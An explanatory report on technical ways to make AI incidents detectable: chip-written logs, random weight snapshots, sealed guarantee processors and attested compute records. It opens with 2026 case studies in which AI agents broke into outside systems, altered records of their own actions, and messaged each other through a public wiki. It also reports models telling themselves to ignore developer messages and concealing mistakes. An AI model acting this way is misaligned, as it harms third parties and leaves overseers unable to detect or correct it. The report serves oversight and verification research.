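# Building Detectable Signatures into AI Systems Before Incidents Occur

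## Why an AI incident can pass unseen, and what a built-in signature is

In arms control, a signature is a trace of an event that someone other than whoever caused it can detect and check. Some signatures arise naturally. An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the rock, and seismometers in other countries register them. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, yet stations as far away as South America detected it. A reactor fire spreads fallout. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The staff first suspected a leak at their own plant, but the mix of radioactive isotopes and the wind direction pointed to a Soviet reactor, and Moscow admitted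 the accident that evening.

An AI incident may have no natural signature. An incident is an event, in testing or in use, in which an AI system causes or comes close to causing serious harm or loss of control (statutes set different thresholds). The system runs on AI chips, the specialised data-centre processors that train and run large models, and the record of what it did is a set of files on the operator's disks. A satellite can photograph the building and its cooling plant, but these look much the same whatever the software is doing. If the operator never reads the files, or reads them and doesn't report the incident, outsiders may have no evidence that it happened.

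A built-in signature is a trace designed in advance so that an incident would leave evidence others can check. Public proposals include logs that chips generate, planted data, recording devices outside the chip, and legal duties to keep records. How much any of these would add depends on how people discover incidents without them, and there are several well-dated cases of that from 2026.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

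Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) broke into it from a test environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had two warnings before the break-in, according to its August technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July a second alert led responders to an internal server where agents had gained administrator-level control. OpenAI took the server offline and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The agents reached the public internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

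Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company announced that it had detected an intrusion "earlier this week" and reported it to law enforcement. It attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but did not know which model powered the agents. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, so it had stopped the attack without identifying the model behind it.

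OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised a new alert, which nobody at first connected with the news from Hugging Face. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they compared records. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI went public on 21 July, thirteen days after the agents first reached the internet and five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

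In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the 19 July alert that set off the response. But the alert came three days after Hugging Face had published, and it concerned activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure that, according to the August report, played no part in the intrusion. Even without the alert, OpenAI might have discovered its link to the intrusion, since Hugging Face held evidence pointing to OpenAI.

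OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 past evaluation runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The test prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic sent notice to the three organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third.

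That search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for an outside review. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so a break-in at another company had gone unnoticed in stored transcripts for seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, ran a second scan on the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case of similar severity. It could do this only because it generally stores such transcripts, which another operator might not do.

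Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the files. In July it described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It later concluded that Claude had explained away considerable evidence that it was on the real internet, and conceded that it had made overly strong claims in July about what Claude believed. Nobody outside the company could have tested either interpretation without the transcripts, one of which Anthropic has since published.

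In the third case, by contrast, the evidence was in public view but nobody was reading it. According to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), AI agents began posting test edits on a public wiki page on 11 May. On 24 May they moved to DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, and used it as a message board. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July.

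Nobody outside OpenAI publicly connected the edits with the company until September. Reuters reported the story on 4 September in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd had found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. About half of the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI. No monitoring system had caught the activity, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*.

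It is disputed when OpenAI learned of the wiki. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks and kept it secret, and four said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, but that "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." The spokesperson also said that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and that OpenAI had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith. As Willison noted, the denial is narrow, covering the legal team's conduct but not whether OpenAI already knew about the wiki.

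*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI later confirmed the incident, again without saying when it had learned of it. The European Commission said that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. The researchers inferred from the site's visitor records that OpenAI staff had probably found the agents and shut them down, because the edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company. If that is right, someone at OpenAI knew by 22 June, more than ten weeks before the public did. But the edits might also have stopped because a batch of test runs ended that day, and the public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

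| Incident | When it happened | Who first noticed | When the developer recognised it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 8–13 July | Hugging Face, within days | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three Claude incidents | From April | Anthropic, searching old files | 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | Anthropic, in a further search | August | After 31 August |
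| German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | A moderator, on 2 June, as spam | Not stated | 4 September, after outsiders found it |

Willison saw no sense in a cover-up because the evidence was on the public internet. That is a fair point about the wiki, but outsiders can't rely on natural signatures when an incident never reaches somebody else's systems. All the incidents in the table did, but much of what goes wrong does not. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases, summarised in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In one, an unreleased model had written instructions into its own context summaries, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. In another, models in training had tried to conceal mistakes and had invented missing data. No outsider could have seen either case.

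Fried and Sabin date the earliest of these six cases to October, eleven months before the announcement, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the last six months. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed the October case only in the spring or later. The framework also sets a voluntary timetable for publishing cases: six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, twelve if it needs a minor investigation, and longer if it is complex. This may well shorten the gap between recognition and disclosure, but it doesn't affect the time before anyone at the company flags a case.

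Outside review has so far depended on the operator's files as well. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined the Hugging Face intrusion at OpenAI's invitation. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July and supplied about 1,300 transcripts, and some of the agents had been altering the records of their own actions. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Nolan cites, compared the terms to a plane-crash inquiry that starts after someone has destroyed the wreckage. Anthropic also decided what access to grant METR, but its terms look much more generous. METR gets eight weeks, which can be extended, and transcripts from outside the incident window, and staff are free to share confidential information.

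All this makes it hard to say how common AI incidents are. In *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of the 2026 cases, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) caution that the record is "selected by disclosure". In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 22 incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026 and included an incident only if the developer, the evaluator or a public authority had published its own account. The rule is sensible, since press stories are often wrong on detail, but it excludes any incident that none of these bodies disclosed. Bouke treats concealment as a missing-data problem, in which estimates of how often agents overstep their limits will be too low by an amount that nobody can calculate from the published cases.

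### Hashes, digital signatures and chained logs

In work on verification, the Prover is the party that must show what it did with its AI systems, and the Verifier is the party that checks. A developer can be the Prover and a regulator the Verifier, or two rival states can each be both. Most verification designs rely on a few standard tools from computer security.

A hash is a short code that a fixed public procedure computes from data. Cryptographers design the procedure so that nobody can feasibly find other data with the same code. This lets a Prover commit to a record without revealing it. The Prover hands over the hash today and keeps the record private. If a question comes up next year, the Prover produces the record, and the Verifier recomputes the hash and checks that it matches.

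A digital signature shows who vouched for a statement, but not whether the statement is true. The signer computes it from the data with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those data. An attestation is a digitally signed statement that comes from hardware. A chip uses a key stored inside it to sign a statement of which chip it is or what software it is running, and someone outside can check the signature. The Verifier then has to trust whoever made the chip and installed the key. This requires less trust than relying on the operator, though it can still be difficult between rival states.

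Engineers also distinguish tamper-proof devices from tamper-evident ones. A tamper-proof device would defeat every attempt to interfere with it, and few security engineers would promise that against an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time. A tamper-evident device only has to bear a detectable mark after interference. The seals that nuclear inspectors place on containers work this way. Someone with cutters can open the container, but an inspector who returns to check it will see the broken seal.

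A hash-chained log applies the same idea to records. Each entry's code depends on the entry and the code before it. Suppose a log of chip-hours has three entries, 12, 40 and 7. A toy rule, far too weak for real use but easy to check by hand, is to multiply the previous code by ten, add the new entry, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The first entry uses zero as the previous code.

| Entry | Chip-hours | Code in the original log | Correct code if entry 2 becomes 10 |
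|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 40 | 63 | 33 |
| 3 | 7 | 55 | 46 |

Suppose the operator later changes the second entry to 10. The rule now gives a code of 33, but the log has 63. If the operator also changes that code to 33, the third entry no longer matches, because its code of 55 was calculated from the old 63 and the rule now gives 46. The same problem carries through every later entry.

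However, an operator who holds the whole log can recompute all the codes from the change onwards and produce a log that is consistent but false. To rule this out, someone else must receive the latest code as the log grows. A Verifier who received the code 55 at the time will not accept 46 a year later. Even then, the chain protects only what was recorded. If the operator wrote 10 in the first place, or switched the log off during the run, the codes will still agree.

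Within those limits, the tool would have been useful in 2026. If OpenAI had deposited a daily hash of its internal incident log with a third party, it could now reveal the relevant entries to show when it recorded the German wiki, and outsiders could check that nobody wrote those entries afterwards.

### Where the proposals came from

The proposals began as ways to check AI developers' claims and compliance with rules, not as responses to incidents. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues asked how developers could make claims about their conduct that others can check. They recommended audit trails for safety-critical systems, security features for AI hardware and the sharing of incident reports. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep records that let an inspector check compliance with rules on large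 training runs. In 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Ben Harack and colleagues and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Mauricio Baker and colleagues examined how to verify agreements between states that do not trust each other.

Most of this work aims to check rules on training, above all how much computing a developer used, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Using the same methods to reveal incidents is a further, less obvious step. Nobody has alleged that the 2026 incidents involved a forbidden training run. The agents were in tests or training that their developers were free to conduct, and the total FLOP count for Saturday 11 July would probably have looked normal. Records of this kind could prove some facts to an investigator, such as that a certain model ran on certain chips at a certain hour, or that a transcript the company produces in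 September is the one it stored in July. The investigator would still need the transcript to find out what the agents did.

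## Logs written by the chip itself

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the most detailed public design for making AI chips keep such records. The design is meant to work even if the Prover is a state with skilled hackers. Shavit looked for evidence inside the chips because a forbidden training run and a permitted one can use the same hardware and differ only in their code and data.

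### Snapshots at random moments

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so the developer splits them into pieces, called shards, and gives one to each chip. The chips update their shards together at every step, so each chip always holds an up-to-date piece of the model. Shavit proposes that each chip copy its shard from time to time.

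On every tick of the chip's clock, there is a tiny chance that the firmware, the low-level code that controls the device, will briefly freeze the chip and send a copy of its shard to long-term storage that the Prover controls. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy. It can keep the hash in a small on-chip memory that nothing else can write to, which suits a data centre with no outside connection. Alternatively, the chip digitally signs the hash, sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and resumes work only when the server confirms receipt.

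The Prover keeps the weights, but the hash commits it to producing the original copy if the Verifier later asks what the chip held.

Snapshot times are random because a Prover who knew the schedule could put other weights in memory just before each snapshot. Randomness also makes it easy to calculate the chance that a chip has logged nothing, which depends only on how long the chip has been working and the average rate of snapshots.

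All this depends on the chip running the right firmware. Shavit proposes building chips that run only firmware digitally signed by the chipmaker, and having chipmakers sign only versions that keep the log. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has already used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests logging a copy of the program too, so that an inspector can later work out which part of memory held the weights.

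Snapshots slow training, because the chips in a training run work in step and one frozen chip can hold up the rest. At Shavit's example rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one chip freeze about every nine seconds. Frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100 chips (a 2022 Nvidia design), according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report from a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers. The rate could be much lower for a run that large, because it leaves traces on so many chips, and Shavit recommends the lowest rate that still catches the runs of interest.

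### How many chips an inspector has to check

The Prover periodically reports the hashes that its chips have logged, along with hashed records of the training runs that produced them. The Verifier then picks chips at random from a register of those the Prover owns. An inspector goes to the data centre, or the Prover removes the chips' storage drives and ships the chips to a neutral site. The inspector confirms each chip's serial number, which shows that the Prover hasn't secretly resold it. The inspector then compares the logged hashes with those the Prover reported, and looks for signs of tampering.

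A log from a single chip can reveal a training run that used thousands of chips. A shard of the model contains millions or billions of values, and the training data, its order, the settings and the random starting point almost entirely determine them. Even if each value is rounded to a single bit, there are far more than 2 to the power of a million possible shards. To account for a logged shard, the Prover has to produce a record of a training run that leads to it, and that record covers the whole run, including the full model and the total FLOP. Refusing to produce a record would count against the Prover, as it does in a financial audit. Shavit proposed that the two sides check these records on a neutral set of computers that both trust, so that the Verifier never sees the raw data. He left a provably secure and efficient checking procedure to future work.

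The Verifier can't open every chip, so Shavit worked out how many would be enough:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · (Tm/T)

Here e is the constant 2.718, and the other symbols have these meanings and values in one of the published cases:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | The result |
| p | Desired probability of finding at least one snapshot from the run | 0.9 |
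| H | FLOP above which a run counts as large | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100) |
| C | Chips that the Prover owns | 100,000 |
| T | Length in days of the part of the run that comes after the first H FLOP | 365 |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period in days | 30 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

An H100 would need about 114,600 days to perform H FLOP, so finishing in a year takes 314 chips, or 0.314% of the Prover's stock. A chip that has worked on the run for 30 days has a 95% chance of having logged at least one snapshot, so one random inspection has roughly a 0.3% chance of finding evidence. After 771 inspections, or about 64 a month for a year, the chance that none has found evidence falls to 10%.

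The caption to Shavit's table of results gives T as 30 days, but the figures match his formula only if Tm is 30 and T is 365. The discrepancy makes little difference. If the run lasted only 30 days, the formula would give a rate of 758 inspections a year, because the run would use many more chips but go through only one round of inspection. Shavit shows more generally that training for longer on fewer chips lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

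The threshold H matters more. A snapshot from the first H FLOP isn't incriminating, because the Prover could have stopped right afterwards. The formula therefore covers runs of at least 2H, which here is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A Verifier who wants to catch runs half that size can halve H, but will need about twice as many inspections. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 also doubles the number of inspections.

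However, the formula favors the Prover by assuming that every chip works at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the same run would need about 785 chips, and about 308 inspections a year would be enough.

The other published cases show that large runs are much easier to catch than small ones. The last three are projections from the research behind Chinchilla.

| Run | H (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
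|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Model with 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| Model with 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^28 | Needs more chips than this | 58 |

Several owners might each contribute a few chips to a shared run, possibly on a government's orders. To catch such runs, an international Verifier would have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. Shavit estimated how many inspectors this would take if there were ten million chips (more than five times the world's stock in 2022), each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the Verifier would need about 232 inspectors,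 fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

The assumption of 1,000 chips per inspector is not outlandish, since it amounts to four or five each working day. The estimate leaves out the people and computers needed to check the training records. For a fixed H, the number of inspections also rises in proportion to the world's computing power. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite the research group Epoch AI's finding that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that pace, keeping the limit at 10^25 FLOP would require twice as many inspectors every ten months. Raising the limit in line with the largest runs, which Shavit thought mattered most, would avoid this.

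### Gaps that have widened since 2023

The design covers only chips that run the logging firmware. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the necessary security features. Shavit doubted that governments could locate all of these chips, but expected them to matter less as faster ones appeared. Two years later, O'Gara and colleagues pointed out that manufacturers were making chips without such mechanisms in growing numbers, which means that each year of delay adds more chips that are hard to monitor.

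Shavit's scheme also doesn't cover small training runs, including most fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Shavit left them out deliberately, because covering them would have meant policing people's personal computers. But smaller runs can now achieve more. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and the trends that might undermine them. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, can produce comparable abilities with much less computing.

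Once a forbidden training run has produced a model, anyone with the weights can copy them undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware, where no log would record it.

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to detect whether a job was AI training. Until someone found one, the Verifier would have to exempt a fraction of the chips, and the guarantee would cover only those that the Prover agreed to have monitored. An incident on an exempt chip would leave no log entry. Ansari reports that software can now identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it on users who are trying to disguise their work.

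The biggest change since 2023 is in how developers use their chips. When Shavit wrote, developers improved models mainly through bigger training runs on a fixed body of data. They have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and into running models, which may now reason at length before they answer.

Reinforcement learning weakens one of Shavit's safeguards. The Prover would log a hash of the training data at the start, before anyone could know what a later snapshot would contain. This makes it hard to invent a matching record afterwards. But in reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the data during training, so that data can't be hashed at the start. Shavit conceded that it was not obvious how to extend the safeguard to reinforcement learning.

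When a developer is only running a model, the weights stay fixed. Shavit thought this case was fairly simple, since the firmware could take snapshots in the same way and the Verifier could match them to a known model. A match would show which model the chip was holding but very little about what the model did, because the same weights can be used to help with homework or to break into a server.

Ansari found almost no proposals in the literature for governing the computing used to run models, and expects training and running to become harder to tell apart. This gap is a loophole in rules on training runs. It matters more for AI incidents, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while a developer was running them in an evaluation.

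### A second processor inside a sealed enclosure

ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a set of 2025 reports on designs that would record much more than snapshots. The basic idea, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees or flexHEG, came from David "davidad" Dalrymple. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, and Petrie and Aarne cover the engineering. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would share a secure enclosure with a much smaller computer called the guarantee processor.

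In the most robust version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip must pass through the guarantee processor. The processor can read and encrypt the data and issue digitally signed statements about what the chip has done. Its design would be open source so that rival states could examine it for hidden functions. Publishing the design is more realistic for a small processor than for a whole AI chip, which contains many of its maker's trade secrets.

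For example, guarantee processors could count the FLOP performed across a cluster. Each processor keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced its data, along with the FLOP each chip has performed, and attaches this list to everything it sends. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher FLOP figure for chips already listed.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With one running total, A would add the 3,000 from B to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is very little compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

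A complete log of operations would be far bigger. By one rough estimate, each chip would log 10 kilobytes per second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte every second. No single guarantee processor could keep a copy for long, so each would have to store and analyse its own part of the log.

Petrie and colleagues call these records "receipts". A receipt describes which data a chip processed and how, and many detailed receipts can be combined into a simple statement, for example that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train. Receipts can also support the claim that a data centre hosted no secret training run, if the declared work accounts for its whole capacity.

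For incidents, a simpler version may be more useful. Petrie and Aarne propose supplementing Shavit's snapshots with a log of the programs the chip ran and its network traffic. The operator could keep these logs on site, to be opened only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box. Or a regulator could receive them after a set delay, when the secrets in them are less sensitive. Either arrangement would be less intrusive than continuous reporting. But if the logs stay closed until an incident, somebody has to detect the incident by other means.

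How strong the enclosure needs to be depends on what the Verifier wants from it. Tamper evidence is enough for verifying what the Prover has already done, as long as inspectors return and nobody could tamper with a large number of chips unnoticed. A Prover who wants to appear compliant gains nothing by breaking into the enclosure if an inspector will later find the damage.

Enforcement limits what the chip can do in future. Suppose the guarantee processor blocks all training runs above a certain size. An owner who no longer minded being caught could open the enclosure, disable the processor and start a larger run. The damage would prove the violation but not prevent it. Enforcement therefore requires the enclosure to detect the intrusion and permanently disable the AI chip, for instance by blowing tiny fuses throughout it, before the owner can bypass the rule.

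A log for investigating incidents only needs to be tamper-evident, which is the easier standard to meet. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres would take two to ten person-years.

### What shipping chips can already do

Ansari sorted the 20 mechanisms into four categories, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

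Some of the parts are in chips that developers already use. The H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory access, data traffic and power. It also has secret keys that Nvidia fuses into the hardware during manufacture, checks its firmware's digital signature, and can produce attestations. But Nvidia's engineers built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a log that the chip's owner might want to falsify. The other features protect customers who share a cloud data centre but don't defend the chip's operation against someone with physical possession of it.

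The mechanisms that would turn these parts into a trustworthy log all fall under "requires R&D", the category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. They include tamper-resistant FLOP counting on the chip, Shavit's snapshots with their training records, and flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use, but a year later Ansari found that nobody had fabricated the full architecture or tested it against physical attack.

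Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. That makes five and a half to eight years, which Ansari rounds up to "6-8+ years". Petrie and Aarne give a similar range for hardware built into the chip, 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the chipmaker starts work. Much of that is the time new chips take to replace old ones.

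It would be faster for a company to replace the network card in each server with one that acts as a guarantee processor, or for the chipmaker to send new firmware to chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne thought two to four years was possible if everything fitted together easily. They aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030, but that no longer looks achievable.

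Shavit's snapshots might be ready sooner than flexHEG, since they need mainly firmware. But chips with the right protections accept only firmware that the manufacturer has digitally signed, so in practice Nvidia would have to cooperate. A log that catches only honest mistakes could use the existing counters and would probably be ready even sooner. It might be somewhat useful within one country, where a regulator can punish a company for falsifying records, but rival states would have little reason to trust it.

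### An incident during an authorised run

Shavit's logs would not have raised an alarm if they had been running at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents in a permitted cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. A hash of a model's weights does not change when the model misbehaves, and the evaluation did not exceed any limit on computing.

Random inspections would probably have missed the chips. If they were the eight H100s in a single server, out of a stock of 100,000 chips, a month's 64 inspections would have had about a 0.5% chance of including one of them. The sampling works for large training runs because they occupy many chips for a long time, which a few misbehaving agents need not do.

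The logs would be more useful once an investigator knew which server to look at. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, that server's eight chips would log between two and three snapshots on average over the three days of the break-in, from 11 to 13 July, with a 91% chance of at least one. The investigator could use a snapshot to confirm which version of the model was on the server, without relying on the company's word.

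The absence of a snapshot would prove much less. If an investigator had wanted to check OpenAI's two-day pause in early July, eight chips that kept running throughout would still have had a 20% chance of logging nothing. More frequent snapshots would lower that chance but cause more interruptions.

Snapshots could help most with models that are still changing. During training, a model may behave differently from one week to the next, and the version that caused an incident may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. Under Shavit's design, the Prover must keep full copies of the model from various points in each run, and the hashes on the chips make it hard to substitute a different copy. An investigator could reload the copy closest to the incident and test it.

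This would work only if the copies still existed. Each copy can take up terabytes, and Shavit's design requires the Prover to keep them only until the Verifier has inspected them. Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident. With monthly inspections, it could have deleted the relevant copy long before then.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG receipts could also be used to verify that safeguards or automated monitors were in place while a model was running. If the receipts included hashes of all the model's inputs and outputs, an investigator could check a company's transcripts against them. This would have been useful in the Hugging Face case, in which some agents had altered the records of their own actions. If the design worked as intended, agents that could rewrite files on a server could not have changed entries inside the guarantee processor.

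But even authentic receipts would not have shown that the evaluation had turned into an attack. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that misuse often depends on what someone does with a computation's result, which the chip cannot observe. Their example is a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which looks the same on the chip whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the model is supposed to search for weaknesses. In Anthropic's cases, the evidence that the test was connected to the real internet was also outside the chip, in the network settings and traffic.

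## Attested records of how computing power was used

Cloud companies and AI developers already record which chips ran, when and for whom, because they need to bill customers and plan capacity. Regulators depend on figures like these. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. But Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. Someone who distrusts a record's author can check the record only if it is linked to something the author doesn't control, such as a key inside a chip or the result another computer gets when it repeats the work.

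### Billing and allocation logs

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that cloud providers add up the computing each large customer uses. The providers would report the totals twice a year to accredited auditors or to the US agency that enforces export controls. The formula is simple:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

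Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly an H100), running at 40% utilisation for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), would perform about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold.

The provider would bill 7.2 million chip-hours for that month regardless of utilisation. Where the provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald suggest assuming a default value or estimating it from power use. With a default of 38%, the same month comes to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put utilisation anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. At 1% and 90%, the same bill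 would represent 2.6 × 10^23 and 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP respectively.

Billing logs also don't show what the chips were doing. Training a new model for a month can produce the same invoice as running agents for a month.

Another gap is that each provider sees only its own customers. If the customer in the example split the work evenly between two providers, each would record 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP and neither would see anything to report. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. That wouldn't help with a developer that owns its data centres, because the developer would be logging its own activity.

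Under the proposal, the provider also compares the sum of all jobs with the total chip-hours it billed. This would catch clerical errors and make falsification take more work, but both figures come from the provider. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely partly on documents that the exporter or chip owner could falsify. They argue that the methods are still worth using because governments could introduce them within about a year and every extra check makes cheating harder. That seems right for a domestic regulator that can demand the underlying accounts and prosecute a company for forging them, but a rival government could do neither.

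### How a chip certifies its work

Baker and colleagues describe a stronger record, the workload certificate, which is a statement about a computing job, digitally signed by the chips that ran it. For example, a certificate can record that certain code and data produced a certain model, or that a certain model generated a given text in response to a given prompt. A limited version already exists as open-source software.

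The process starts when the machine is switched on. Under secure boot, a chip runs only firmware and operating system software that an approved party, usually the manufacturer, has digitally signed. Under measured boot, the machine also computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads. Together, these hashes, called measurements, identify the software the machine started with.

The Verifier then sends the machine a random number. The hardware combines this number with the measurements and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Because the random number is new each time, the Prover can't reuse an attestation from when the machine was running the right software. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, describe how the recipient confirms the signature using the manufacturer's public certificates, then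 compares the measurements with the values it expects. If both checks pass, the Verifier knows which software the machine started with, without relying on the Prover's claims.

In Baker and colleagues' outline, the system software can certify individual jobs. The Prover declares whether a job is training a model or running one, and where in memory the weights and data will be. The software compares this declaration with the code and with the data moving through the machine. It then either tests the job or signs a log that the Verifier can test later.

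Comparing the declaration with the job is the hard part. The system software can't assume that whatever leaves the cluster is the model the Prover declared, so it has to identify the real weights from the machine's internal activity. Baker and colleagues list doing this reliably as an open research problem.

The earlier steps are already on the market as confidential computing. Intel and AMD sell processors that can isolate a virtual machine from the computer's owner, and Nvidia's H100 has a matching mode. Microsoft offers confidential AI on its Azure cloud, and Shiina and colleagues mention similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used some of these features to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

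These products mainly protect a cloud company's customers, but in verification the company that owns the machines is under suspicion. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips are robust enough for verification.

### Checking that no certificate is missing

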